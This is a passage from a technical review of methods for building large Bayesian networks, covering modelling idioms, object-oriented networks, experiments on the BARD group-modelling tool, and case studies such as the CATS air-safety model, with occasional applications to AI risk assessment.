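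The reconciliation idiom gives each model its own node for the quantity. Both nodes are parents of a true-or-false node that represents agreement between them. The analyst sets this node to true, so evidence in either model then changes the other. If the two models are otherwise independent and the quantity is either high or low, the results are:

| Model A: probability of "high" | Model B: probability of "high" | Probability of agreement | Reconciled probability of "high" |
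|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

Two models that both give 0.30 produce a reconciled probability of 0.16. That is correct if the quantity was equally likely to be high or low at the start and each model has its own evidence for "low". If both models use the same base rate or the same incident data, the network counts that information twice.

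Neil and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot be reconciled when they flatly contradict each other, and the network then has no valid answer. A near-contradiction is easier to miss. In the third row, the reconciled probability of 0.50 looks like ignorance, although both models were almost certain. The 0.02 probability of agreement is the warning sign, and the analyst must check it before setting the node to true.

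Separately built models may also differ in their variables. Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging*, point out that using a single integrated model means assuming that everything fits together without contradiction. They instead compare the separate models and average their results. Bayesian averaging gives more weight to models under which the observed evidence was more probable.

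### A core module and four satellites

Neil and colleagues demonstrate the idioms on a simplified version of a network that Neil and Fenton's company, Agena, built for a client. The client wanted to predict the safety risk of software-based systems as early as the invitation to tender, update the prediction during development, and judge the independent organisations that tested the systems.

The core module connects the supplier to the test results. Supplier quality and problem difficulty influence how often the system fails, and risk is the frequency of failure multiplied by its severity. The test results depend on both the risk and the quality of the testing. Test quality in turn depends on the complexity of the product and the competence of the testers. Each of the four satellite modules covers one variable in the core:

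| Satellite | Contents | Connection to the core |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Financial loss and harm to people | Reconciliation |
| Supplier quality | The supplier's strategy and resources | Reconciliation |
| Test quality | Coverage, diversity and resources of the tests | Reconciliation |
| Testers' competence | Past competence and its relevance to this system | Induction |

Suppose a system passes nearly all its tests. In the core module, either low risk or poor testing could explain this result. If an assessor then enters poor coverage in the test-quality satellite, the reconciliation node passes this evidence to the core and the estimated risk rises. Each satellite connects to the core through one quantity, so the team responsible for test quality could add another measure of it without editing the other modules. An AI developer could use a similar layout, with a core that connects dangerous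 capabilities to evaluation results and a satellite for the evaluators' competence.

The example also shows that encapsulation prevents name conflicts while variables stay inside their modules. "Resources" appears in two satellites with different meanings, and "competence" refers to the supplier in one module and to the testers in another. Software that merges variables by name, as some fragment systems do, could combine these by mistake unless they had different identifying attributes.

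Neil and colleagues publish the graph of this network but not its probabilities, and they do not compare its predictions with real failures. They report that the client's version was larger, and that another of their networks, for vehicle reliability, had 350 nodes. The example shows that idioms and objects can be used together in a commercial model, but it does not show whether the model was accurate.

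### Completeness, speed and quality

Neil and colleagues call the five idioms complete for software assessment because they could use them to build every network they had met in that field. This is a weak test, since they had derived the idioms from their own networks. The cause–consequence idiom is also just a single arrow, so any graph can be built from it alone. The claim of completeness is therefore informative only if each arrow also fits the type of reasoning that its idiom describes.

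Neil and colleagues drew the five idioms from systems engineering and expected that modellers in other fields might need to add new ones. An AI risk model, for instance, would probably need a specific pattern for attackers who adapt to defences, and none of the five is one.

They also report that idioms speed up development and lead to better networks, and that relative novices used them to build realistic graphs. They give no development times, error counts or comparisons with modellers who worked without idioms. Neil and Fenton repeat the claims about speed and quality in *Improved Methods for building large-scale Bayesian Networks* (2005), after further projects that included models of mid-air collisions in UK airspace and of financial losses at banks. They say they would "hesitate to claim" that their heuristics amount to a methodology, but they consider them productive and reproducible.

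Neil and Fenton also had a commercial interest in the method. In 2005 Neil was chief technology officer of Agena and Fenton its chief executive, and Neil and colleagues had listed their company affiliations in the 2000 paper. Nielsen worked for Hugin, whose software was the model for the SERENE tool. Queen Mary University of London's *Causal Bayesian reasoning tools for critical decision making*, a statement written to demonstrate the impact of its research, lists idioms among the work behind Agena's software. It reports that the software gained more than 4,500 registered users between 2014 and 2020, several hundred of them commercial. These figures show demand for the software, but not how many users relied on idioms or whether idioms improved their models.

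### Idioms for legal evidence

Fenton, Neil and the psychologist David Lagnado later adapted the idioms to legal evidence. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018) applied them to a Dutch murder case from 2011. A court convicted a man of killing his wife during a walk, and on appeal the defence presented evidence about another possible killer.

Their most common pattern is the evidence accuracy idiom, a version of the measurement idiom in which a witness's statement depends on both the truth and the witness's credibility. A credible witness is 99 times as likely to make a statement if it is true as if it is false, while a witness who is not credible is equally likely to make it either way. If a witness who is not credible is also as likely to assert something as to deny it, a 10% doubt about credibility lowers the ratio from 99 to about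 16. An AI risk model could treat incident reports the same way.

Other idioms represent motive, opportunity and the competition between two explanations. For competing explanations, the modeller adds a constraint node so that exactly one is true and each side of the case can have its own branch of the network. The modeller has to set the evidence on this node carefully, because simply ruling out "both" and "neither" can change the explanations' probabilities even when they already add up to one. For example, if two independent explanations start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, they change to 0.16 and 0.84.

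The four modellers first spent 30 minutes to three hours each on separate drafts. According to Fenton and colleagues, the drafts were reasonably consistent in variables and causal structure, and differed mainly in level of detail. The group then combined the drafts, and the whole model took about 25 hours of work. The model's probability of guilt was 1% before any evidence, rose to 96% after most of the prosecution's evidence, fell to 46% after the evidence about the other suspect, and ended at 74%.

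The similarity of the drafts is some of the best evidence from practice that idioms make modelling repeatable. However, the modellers knew the method well, three of them had helped to develop the legal idioms, and nobody drafted a network without idioms for comparison. Fenton and colleagues also didn't measure how similar the drafts were.

The modellers tested the finished model by changing its 99 independent probabilities one at a time. Only seven changes could raise the probability of guilt above 95%, and only two could raise it above 99%. This test would not reveal the combined effect of several errors or a mistake in the graph. The modellers later identified a structural weakness in their use of "credibility" to mean both honesty and accuracy. A visit to the scene had shown that an apparently honest witness would have struggled to see what he reported. Following the idiom, they had included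 a node for the reliability of the evidence, but they still had to define it properly.

### Medicine and product safety

*Medical idioms for clinical Bayesian network development* (Kyrimi, Neves and colleagues, 2020) proposes ten idioms for medicine. The modeller first classifies each variable by its clinical role, such as condition, symptom, risk factor or treatment, and then uses a flowchart to choose an idiom. Many of the ten are specialised versions of the general idioms. In the manifestation idiom, for instance, symptoms and test results are imperfect measurements of a disease. The idioms can overlap. A broken leg, for example, is both a sign of injury and a risk factor for bleeding.

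The treatment idiom addresses a problem that the original five did not. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so treated patients may do worse even if the treatment helps. To predict the effect of a treatment, the modeller removes the arrows leading into the treatment node.

AI safeguards could present the same problem. Suppose half of all AI models are high-risk, and developers apply strong safeguards to 80% of high-risk models but only 20% of low-risk ones. Safeguards halve the chance of an incident, from 0.4 to 0.2 for high-risk models and from 0.04 to 0.02 for low-risk ones. Incidents are still more common among models with safeguards (0.164) than among those without (0.112). Once the arrow from risk to safeguards is removed, the network correctly gives the probability of an incident as 0.11 if every model has safeguards and 0.22 if none does.

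Kyrimi and colleagues also provide an idiom for asking what would have happened under a different treatment. It uses two copies of the network with shared background variables, one for the actual case and one for the hypothetical. A similar pattern could help investigators estimate whether a missing safeguard would have prevented an AI incident.

Kyrimi and colleagues checked the idioms against published networks. One network for head injuries, which other researchers had learned entirely from data, represented a brain scan result as a cause of the patient's outcome and a delay in reaching hospital as a consequence of it. Both arrows were wrong according to the idioms. Two expert-built networks, a revised one for head injuries and one for blood-clotting problems after trauma, were consistent with the idioms. This agreement is unsurprising because Kyrimi and colleagues cite the papers behind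 both networks among the work that inspired the idioms. The faulty network was a fairer test, though a simple check of the order of events would also have found its errors.

Kyrimi and colleagues also report that idioms made it easier to question clinicians, explain networks to them and have them review the structure. These are useful observations from a project in which clinicians took part, but the paper includes no measurements of these benefits and leaves comparisons with other methods for future work.

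Product safety is closer to AI risk in that regulators often have to judge new products with little history. With support from the UK government's Office for Product Safety and Standards, Hunte, Neil and Fenton (2020), in *Product risk assessment*, criticised RAPEX, the main method that UK and EU regulators used, for its limited treatment of uncertainty and causes. In *Product safety idioms* (2022), they introduced idioms that they consider sufficient to build full models of a wide range of products, even without test data. If they are right, regulators could start from a common structure for a new product, but the probabilities would have to come largely from experts, and idioms do not make those judgements more accurate.

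Neil and Fenton co-authored the legal, medical and product-safety work, so its spread across fields is not independent confirmation. Other researchers have also created idioms. Vlek and colleagues, for example, designed one for variations in a crime scenario, such as two possible murder weapons that would leave the same injury.

### When the graph is not enough

Onnes, Dastani and colleagues showed in *Extending Idioms for Bayesian Network Construction with Qualitative Constraints* (2024) that a modeller can copy an idiom's graph correctly and still fail to reproduce the intended reasoning. Their main example is the medical idiom for two conditions that share a symptom. According to its description, if a patient has the symptom, learning that one condition is present should make the other less likely.

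They used lung cancer and coronary artery disease as the conditions and chest pain as the symptom. Lung cancer has a prior probability of 0.2 and artery disease 0.25. They then compared two probability tables for the same graph:

| | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain with both conditions | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| With lung cancer only | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| With artery disease only | 0.35 | 0.70 |
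| With neither | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Artery disease, given chest pain | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Artery disease, given chest pain and lung cancer | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Both tables look reasonable, and in both, each condition raises the probability of chest pain. In the second table, lung cancer accounts for the pain and makes artery disease less likely, which is the idiom's intended effect, but in the first table it makes artery disease more likely.

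Onnes and colleagues therefore add constraints on the probabilities to the graph and its description. For two independent causes, the intended pattern requires that:

P(effect | both) × P(effect | neither) ≤ P(effect | first only) × P(effect | second only)

The first table fails this test because 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 is larger than 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175. The second passes because 0.09 is smaller than 0.525. The earlier noisy-OR table for phishing and exploit attacks also passes, since 0.03 is smaller than 0.18.

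A test can fail even when the probabilities are right. Suppose that stolen credentials and a software flaw are each present with probability 0.2, and that the probability of a breach is 0.5 with both, 0.02 with either alone and 0.01 with neither. After a breach, learning that credentials were stolen raises the probability of a flaw from 0.71 to 0.86. The test fails because the two causes work together, so the modeller should keep the probabilities and choose a different idiom.

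Software could test an idiom's constraints whenever experts revise a probability table, which makes idioms more useful for checking a model. Onnes and colleagues work only with yes-or-no variables, and their version of the test covers only effects with exactly two causes. They leave open how much such constraints would help experts who build networks themselves.

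## Experiments on inference speed, learning and group model building

Neil and Fenton had no comparison group for their claims about idioms. Experiments on object structure do have comparisons, but most of them test what software can do once the modules exist. In these tests, classes and interfaces made calculation much faster and helped software learn from small datasets. Researchers have also run controlled studies of people building Bayesian networks, with large positive results, but those studies tested a tool for structured group work, and none of the participants divided a model into modules.

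### A missile battalion, with and without objects

Koller and Pfeffer did not report running times for their 1997 language. Pfeffer, Koller and colleagues (1999) measured them for a successor, SPOOK, which they tested on a model of military units. In SPOOK, an object can be related to another without being part of it, as a battalion is related to its location. SPOOK can also represent uncertainty about how many parts an object has, which the 1997 language could not.

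The model describes a missile battalion, its four batteries, and the launchers, radars and vehicles in each battery. Pfeffer and colleagues started from separate Bayesian networks for battalions and batteries. To reason across them, an analyst had to enter a conclusion from one network into another as if it were an observation, which has no sound meaning in probability theory. The links that pass only marginal distributions between networks have a similar fault.

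In the single SPOOK model, evidence about one object changes the probabilities for others. The probability that a particular battery had been hit started at 0.06 and rose to 0.44 once the battalion was known to be under heavy fire. It fell to 0.28 when no reports of damage to the battery's launchers came in, then rose to 0.33 when the analyst learned that the surroundings were good for hiding, which made the lack of reports weaker evidence that the battery had not been hit.

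SPOOK adapts Koller and Pfeffer's method of doing the calculations inside each object and passing on only a summary table. It stores each battery's table and reuses it for any other battery of the same class when the query is the same.

Pfeffer and colleagues compared this method with unrolling the model into a flat network and running standard inference. Each battery had 11 groups of units, and the flat network grew from 750 to 5,500 nodes as they added units to each group. Both methods used the same underlying inference program. With four units per group, the times were:

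| Method | Seconds per query | Largest clique |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 1,292 | 18 nodes |
| Object by object, without stored tables | 46 | 8 nodes |
| Object by object, with stored tables | 9 | 8 nodes |

Calculating object by object made inference 28 times as fast, and reusing stored tables made it a further five times as fast. The first gain depends partly on the software used for the comparison. The flat network had a clique of 18 nodes because the program built its junction tree with a standard rule of thumb, which missed a better tree. If all the variables were binary, a clique of that size would need a table of 262,144 entries, while a clique of eight would need only 256. Pfeffer and colleagues point out that algorithms for finding optimal trees already existed, though most programs did not use them. Such an algorithm might have removed much of the 28-fold difference, but it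 would not have provided the savings from reuse.

The modules therefore helped inference mainly by providing a good way to divide the calculation, which the modellers had already found when they described the battalion in terms of batteries and groups. A team might not get the same benefit if its modules follow its own organisation chart and share many variables.

### Counting identical parts

The number of units in each group would still have been a problem without a further shortcut. Suppose a variable depends on how many of ten attack pathways succeed. A node that counts the successes would have ten parents, so its table would cover 1,024 combinations. If the pathways are instances of one class with the same inputs, it does not matter which succeed, so the software can add them one at a time.

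In the earlier example, each pathway succeeds with probability 0.2 if the attacker's capability is high. With one pathway, the probabilities of zero and one success are 0.8 and 0.2. Adding a second gives 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 for zero, one and two successes. After the tenth pathway, the software has 11 numbers instead of a table with 1,024 rows. Doing the same for low capability and averaging the results gives the earlier probability of 0.0098 for five or more successes.

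The intermediate steps also give the answer for every smaller number of pathways, so a model can include uncertainty about the number of pathways with almost no extra computation. In the battalion model, queries took at most 11 seconds with this shortcut, even with ten units per group, while query time grew exponentially without it.

The shortcut works only for interchangeable parts. If an analyst has evidence about one particular pathway, the software must treat that pathway separately. Tracking several properties at once also takes more computation, because the properties may be correlated. For example, three separate counts over nine units have 1,000 possible joint values.

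### Objects that share other objects

Every model in the timing experiment contained one battalion. All its units shared the same weather and location, but this caused no difficulty because the units were linked to both through the battalion.

A second battalion at the same location would be harder to handle. If battalion 1 supports battalion 2 and both depend on the same location, the interface between the two battalions no longer separates them, because the location also connects them. Adding the whole location object to their interface would restore the separation but could make the interface huge. SPOOK instead puts the attributes of all named objects in one top-level network and does the calculations in that network. This gives correct answers, but the top-level network grows with every named object.

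An AI risk model could resemble either case. A set of generic attack pathways that all take attacker capability as an input is like the units in one battalion. A model of named developers, attackers and companies, each connected to several others, is closer to the case that Pfeffer and colleagues did not time. They also caution that they worked with only one domain.

### Learning one table from many instances

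Object structure can also help a team learn from data. Langseth and Bangsø (2001), in *Parameter learning in object-oriented Bayesian networks*, proposed treating the records from every instance of a class as records of the class. Langseth (2002), in *Bayesian Networks with Applications in Reliability Analysis*, summarises their proof that this speeds up learning when the instances share the same probabilities.

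This is because each table gets more data. Suppose ten pathways contain the same attack step, which succeeds 40% of the time, and each pathway has 20 recorded attempts. An estimate from one pathway's records has a typical error of about 0.11. Pooling all 200 records reduces this to about 0.035. Without pooling, the team would need 200 records for every pathway to get the same accuracy.

Pooling can also give misleading estimates. Suppose the step succeeds 30% of the time in five of the pathways and 50% in the other five. The pooled estimate will be close to 40%, which is off by about 10 percentage points for every pathway, and more data will not correct the error.

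| Records per pathway | Typical error, separate estimates | Typical error, pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

With 20 records per pathway, the two methods are about equally accurate, even though pooling wrongly assumes that the instances are identical. Pooling would be the better choice with fewer records and the worse one with more. The assumption is therefore most useful when data are scarce, which is also when it is hardest to tell from the data that it is wrong. Modellers of AI incidents are likely to be in this position.

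For instances that are only roughly alike, Langseth and Bangsø propose Bayesian model averaging. The software considers versions of the model with shared and separate tables for the instances, and weights each version by how well the data support it. The simpler shared version can keep much of the weight when there are few records, but the weight moves to the separate tables as evidence of a difference accumulates.

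### Learning the arrows

Langseth and Nielsen extended the idea to learning the graph. Their software adds or removes arrows in a class, and each change applies to every instance, which leaves far fewer graphs to search. For the farm with four cows, they put the number of possible flat networks at about 10^95 and the number of object-oriented ones at no more than 10^22.

The interfaces were the hardest part because if the software gives one cow a new outside influence, such as a particular mother, it must find a matching influence for every other cow of that class. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of instances. Langseth and Nielsen therefore recommend asking experts which outside variables each module could depend on.

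The researchers rebuilt the car insurance network from six classes, then asked colleagues which arrows it could contain. The colleagues knew the method but had not seen the network. They received the 27 variables already sorted into modules, with all the arrows removed, and answered questions such as whether a person's age could directly influence anything in the driver module. In about ten minutes they reduced the 702 possible arrows to 253, which included all 52 arrows in the real network.

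This informal test is one of the few measurements of how module boundaries affect the people who build a network. The result is encouraging because people answered questions about whole modules quickly, and their answers did not rule out any true arrow. However, people who already knew the correct network chose the modules. The subject was also familiar, since most people know roughly how cars and drivers affect insurance claims. Experts on AI risk might wrongly exclude an arrow, and the learning software would then never find it.

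Langseth and Nielsen next generated artificial records from the insurance network, deleted a quarter of the entries at random, and had software reconstruct the network. One version used the colleagues' list of excluded arrows, and the standard version did not. Langseth and Nielsen then hid 13 of the 27 variables and compared each learned network's predictions of claim costs with the true network's in 25,000 cases.

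| Training records | Relative error, standard learning | Relative error, with excluded arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 8,000 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The extra information halved the error with 2,000 records and made much less difference with 8,000. None of this gain came from sharing data, because each class in the insurance network occurs only once. Langseth and Nielsen note that a flat learning method could use the same list of excluded arrows, but the modules were useful because they made the list easy to obtain.

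The farm model was a better test of sharing because it contained two milk cows and two meat cows. When the software was given information about which cows were alike, it learned a more accurate model from the same number of records. But the artificial data came from a model in which cows of the same type were identical, so this result is the best case for sharing.

Langseth and Nielsen also tested the effect of putting an instance in the wrong class. Treating a meat cow as a milk cow made the learned model less accurate. They then let the software choose the class by learning a model under each option and keeping the one that best fitted the data and the prior beliefs. Averaged over five runs, the result was about as good as with the correct class. They had deliberately made the two types of cow similar. With the original, more distinct types, ten records were enough to classify the cow correctly.

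Trying every combination of classes becomes infeasible when many instances are doubtful. Ten instances that could each belong to any of three classes have 59,049 possible classifications. The software therefore reconsiders one instance at a time, which is faster but may miss the best overall classification. Langseth and Nielsen did not measure running times in any of these experiments.

### BARD: people building networks in groups

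The largest experiments on people building Bayesian networks came from CREATE, a US intelligence research programme to improve how analysts reason and write reports. One of its four teams developed BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi). Delphi is a structured method for group judgement in which people first answer alone and anonymously, then see the others' answers and revise their own.

BARD divides the work into six steps: understanding the problem, choosing variables, drawing arrows, entering probabilities, testing the network, and writing a report. At each step, participants must publish their own attempt before seeing anyone else's. They can return to earlier steps at any time. A facilitator may combine their work into a group answer. The software also supplies training, a report template, and automatically generated explanations of the network.

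The team ran three experiments and reported the results as Glass' Δ, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the comparison group's standard deviation. A value of 0.8 or more is usually considered large.

#### Networks without groups

In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) tested a version of BARD without its group features. Twenty-nine people used it to solve three reasoning problems, while another 30 used a word processor after general training in probability. The problems included traps such as evidence from sources that were not independent. Each person had two and a half hours per problem, and the best performers received bonuses.

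The people who built networks earned 48% of the available marks, compared with 32% for the others (Δ = 0.85). The difference was larger on the questions explicitly posed in the problems, at 48% against 20% (Δ = 1.62). Better-organised reports therefore cannot account for the result, although a report template alone could raise the marks given for explanations and background information.

Training may account for some of the network group's advantage, because that group had up to 3.5 hours of it and the comparison group had 1.5. Cruz and colleagues also assigned people to groups by the dates they had signed up for, so the assignment was not fully random. Still, the experiment shows that beginners can build small networks and get better answers with them after half a day of training.

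#### Groups without probabilities

In *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, Crawford, Bolger and colleagues (2020) studied only the graph. People with a little training drew graphs for two problems, rated six other graphs for each problem, and could then revise their own. Crawford and colleagues scored every graph against a correct one.

The revised and top-rated graphs were both better than the first attempts, with values of Δ between 0.5 and 1.3. Choosing the top-rated graph worked better than revising, and seemed quicker and easier. This suggests that it could be worth the extra effort for a team building a risk model to have several people draft a module independently and then rate the drafts.

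The process was only partly a real group discussion. Participants believed the other graphs came from members of their group, but the researchers had collected them earlier from similar people and chosen which to show. The researchers also supplied the list of possible variables, which removed one of the harder parts of modelling.

#### The complete system

In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) tested the whole system with 256 participants. They randomly assigned 58 to work alone with Google's office software and the other 198 to 25 BARD teams of six to nine people. The individuals also learned pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly.

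The participants worked on three problems over five weeks. The second problem tested explaining away, in which confirming one cause of an event makes another less likely. The third, about a cyberattack, tested whether people gave too much weight to evidence from dependent sources. Both of these problems had a second part that added new evidence. Markers scored each report against a list of correct answers and observations, without knowing which group had written it.

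| Problem | Maximum score | Individuals' average | BARD teams' average | Glass' Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Explaining away, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 2.2 for both parts |
| Explaining away, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 | |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 1.4 for both parts |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 | |

The teams scored clearly higher on every problem. About half of the participants in each condition dropped out before the end, but Korb and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that dropout explains the difference. The markers might have recognised BARD reports by their layout, so the researchers disguised 30 reports as coming from the other condition and found no effect on the scores.

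It is harder to tell which part of BARD was responsible, because the teams differed from the individuals in having more people, more training, a report template and a tool for building networks. Korb and colleagues did not test groups working without BARD, but they think it highly unlikely that such groups could have outperformed the BARD teams.

They also note that the average effect was twice as large as in the experiment on individuals (1.7 against 0.8), and take this as tentative evidence that collaboration adds to the benefit of building networks. The scores support this only weakly. BARD teams earned 41% of the available marks, less than the 48% individuals earned with the simpler version. The effect was larger because the comparison group scored much lower, at 17% instead of 32%. The two experiments also recruited different people, and only the one on individuals took place in a laboratory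 with bonuses for good answers.

Korb and colleagues had expected BARD's advantage to increase in the harder second parts. It did in the explaining-away problem but not in the cyberattack problem. The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether networks help more as problems get harder. Even the harder parts were far simpler than a realistic risk model.

Two further gaps matter for large AI risk models. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the main limitations of Bayesian networks, but Korb and colleagues did not test this because the problem texts supplied the probabilities. They also marked the written reports without assessing the quality of the networks.

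BARD divides the work by stage rather than by subject. Everyone on a team chooses variables for the whole problem, then draws arrows for it, and so on. In a modular project, one group might work on phishing and another on malware, and their modules would connect only at the interfaces. BARD's process could help each group build its own module. But the experiments do not show whether the modules would fit together, since no participant had to agree on an interface or notice a cause that two modules shared.

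### A trial of modular against flat construction

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to build or revise the same model in modular and flat form. Such a trial would help test the usual arguments for modules. For example, Samiullah, Albrecht and Nicholson (2017) state in *The iOOBN framework* that classes let several people build a large model in parallel after agreeing only on the interfaces, and that they make changes less likely to introduce errors. Their case study rebuilt a model that was already object-oriented, so it could not test these claims against a flat network.

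Samiullah and colleagues also observe that object-oriented networks are still a small proportion of Bayesian networks. They suggest that the extra work may not be worthwhile for small or one-off models, that most software does not support classes, and that modellers lack guidelines for using them. A trial could help show how large or long-lived a model must be before the extra work is worthwhile.

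The researchers would first simulate a world with known true probabilities and several attack pathways that share some causes. They would give every team the same documents and amount of training, and randomly assign half the teams to software with classes and half to flat software. All teams should use the same group process, so that an effect like BARD's isn't mistaken for an effect of modularity. The flat teams should be free to copy and paste, as they would in practice.

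After the teams had built their models, the researchers would announce changes to the simulated world. The formal results on classes suggest what might happen:

| Change | Main risk of error | Likely advantage of classes |
|---|---|---|
| A new probability for a step that ten pathways use | Missing one of the copies | Large |
| An extra step inside one type of pathway | Disturbing other parts of the model | Moderate |
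| A defence that several pathways share | Treating the shared defence as separate defences | Uncertain |
| Three levels of attacker capability instead of two | Leaving old tables in place | Small |

The researchers would record the hours spent, the tables edited and the updates missed. They would also compare each model's answers with the truth, including answers about several pathways at once, which would show the effect of omitting a shared cause.

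Such a trial would need many participants, because each team produces only one score. Korb and colleagues calculated that detecting an effect size of 0.8 requires about 21 scores in each condition. With five people per team, that means 42 teams and 210 people. Detecting an effect half as large would require about four times as many people.

A smaller first experiment could test revision alone. The researchers could build one model in both forms, check that the two give identical answers, and ask individual modellers to make the same changes to one form or the other. This would need a fifth as many people and avoid differences in how well the teams had built their models. It would measure how often people forget to update a copy, which is the main problem classes are meant to solve, but it would not show whether separate teams can agree on interfaces.

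The same test could be run on language models, which can also propose graphs and probabilities. It would need newly simulated problems, because well-known networks such as the insurance example are in public repositories and may have been in the models' training data. The language model would build the whole network at once in one version and one module at a time in another. Working by module might produce fewer wrong arrows within each part but more missing arrows between parts, so researchers should count the two kinds of error separately.

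## Case reports: building, testing and revising large risk models

No trial has compared modular with flat construction, so the best evidence about large models comes from reports by the teams that built them. These reports can show that a team divided a model into parts, joined them and got the result to run, but not that a flat network would have done worse, because no team built both. They also overstate how often such models succeed, since few teams publish accounts of failed ones.

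Four models from outside AI are documented well enough to compare. The largest is the Causal Model for Air Transport Safety, or CATS. In 1992 a cargo plane crashed into an apartment block in Amsterdam, and in 2001 the Dutch parliament demanded a model to show that more traffic at Schiphol airport would not increase the potential for disaster. Parliament later dropped the demand for proof, but the work continued. *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (Netherlands Ministry of Transport, Public Works and Water Management, 2009), the project's final report, describes a network that calculates the probability of an accident and compares safety measures.

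*Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks (OOBN) for Aviation Accident Modeling* (Shih, Ancel and Jones, 2012) presents a NASA model of accidents in which the crew loses control of the aircraft in flight. NASA wanted to know how much its planned safety technologies would reduce such accidents.

In *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods*, Straub and Der Kiureghian (2010) built a small demonstration model of a railway between two cities, with bridges exposed to hazards such as storms. The model updates the risk estimate as measurements and damage reports arrive.

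*From Science to Management* (Johnson, Abal and colleagues, 2014) described a model of *Lyngbya*, a toxic blue-green alga, in Deception Bay, Australia. The model was meant to show what triggers a bloom and which changes on land would help prevent one.

| | Air accidents (CATS) | Loss of control (NASA) | Railway | Algal blooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1,400 nodes and 5,000 arrows, covering 33 accident scenarios | Three modules at the top level, with others nested inside | Three bridges and three control systems over ten years | 23 nodes in five modules, plus a separate management network |
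| Builders | A consortium of Dutch and British organisations | A NASA-led team with outside experts | Two researchers | A science group and a management group |
| How the parts were joined | Conversion into a single network | Object-oriented interfaces | Object-oriented interfaces | A simulation of water flowing into the bay |
| Main check on the whole | Calibration to past accident rates | Comparison with accident data | Whether the results made sense | Discussion by both groups |
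| Later history | Transfer to a research institute in 2010 | Use in a 2013 review of NASA's research | Published as a demonstration | Extension beyond the original region |

### Dividing the work

The CATS consortium began with a separate model for each type of accident, mainly so that different organisations could work in stages. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR drew the sequence of events in each scenario. For instance, if a system fails during take-off, the crew may or may not reject the take-off, and the aircraft may or may not stop on the runway. The consultancy DNV traced each event to its causes with fault trees, which show the combinations of failures that produce an event. Delft University of Technology built the Bayesian network and its software, and two smaller consultancies built the database and user interface.

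Aviation specialists already knew event sequences and fault trees, so they could discuss their part of the model without learning about Bayesian networks. The builders modelled human error in separate modules for flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance technicians. In more than 100 places in the full model, preventing an accident depends on a human action. The builders used separate instances of the flight crew module where conditions differ, because a crew may be more tired at the end of a flight than at the start.

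In the algae project, the division followed what each group of experts knew. The science group chose 22 factors that might trigger a bloom, and the modellers later sorted them into modules for water, sea water, air, light and nutrients. The management group listed the farms, sewage plants and other sources of nutrients on land, and estimated the emissions from each under current, planned and best practice.

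NASA's model uses its environment module twice, once at the top level and once inside the module for failures of aircraft systems. Shih and colleagues present this as a benefit of reuse, but do not say whether the two instances share weather. If they do not, the model has the same fault as a model that gives two attack pathways separate defences when the pathways share a single defence.

### Prototypes and placeholders

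In papers from 1996 and 2000, Mahoney and Laskey treated building a large network as an engineering process. A team first builds a working prototype with simple placeholder modules for the unfinished parts, then refines it repeatedly.

In the earlier example of two attack pathways, a placeholder for pathway B needs only two numbers, its probabilities of success given high and low attacker capability. With values of 0.20 and 0.02, the probability of a breach is 0.136. If the team is unsure of the first number and tries 0.40, the probability of a breach rises to 0.184. This change is large enough to justify developing pathway B properly. If the result had barely changed, the team could have worked on something else first.

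A placeholder also fixes the interface before anyone has studied the module in detail, so the team may face a costly interface change later.

CATS had something close to both practices. NLR first estimated the probability of each event directly from accident data, and DNV later added fault trees showing the causes. In November 2006 the consortium also piloted miniCATS, which covered only the scenario in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot included the event sequence, the fault trees and the human-error module, so it tested every kind of connection on a small scale two years before the whole model was ready.

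The project was less successful at defining the model's purpose. In a first round of interviews, members of its expert and advisory groups said that the goal was not entirely clear and that this was hampering development. According to the ministry's report, the requirements were still not completely settled at the end. The ministry had also told the builders to stop spending money on discussions with users outside the pilot sessions. Unsettled requirements are a serious problem for a modular project, because the questions people will use a model to answer determine what its modules must pass to each other.

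### Joining the parts

The CATS builders converted all their diagrams into a single Bayesian network. Their report lists the removal of "artificial transfer points" between the different types of diagram as an advantage. The network could then represent links between scenarios, such as the one between engine failure, fuel starvation and aborted landings. CATS, the largest of the four models, was therefore built in modules, but the finished network did not keep them behind interfaces. It supports the claim that organisations can build parts separately, but provides little evidence on whether encapsulation helps to maintain a network of that size.

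To keep track of the parts, the consortium gave every node a unique code based on its place in the chain of events. If a user sets two values that cannot both hold, the software keeps the one closer to the accident and reports the conflict. This keeps the calculation from crashing, but the retained value may be the wrong one.

In the algae project, the modellers connected the two networks through a simulation of the water catchment. A user proposes a change on land, the management network gives the expected nutrient discharge, the simulation moves the nutrients to the bay, and the science network gives the probability of a bloom. Information flows only one way because the management network collects and displays probabilities without updating them. Users therefore cannot use an observed bloom to revise the estimate of which sources on land are releasing nutrients.

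Straub and Der Kiureghian had to redesign their bridge module to fit it into a larger model. Each bridge has five uncertain strengths and a vertical load that affect whether it survives in every year. A direct model would have linked the results for all the years in one unmanageable group, so they added a single variable for the bridge's overall capacity to resist the hazard and compared that capacity with each year's load. For one structure over 20 years, the preparatory calculations took about an hour on an ordinary computer of the time, and each later update took about a second.

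### Tests of single modules

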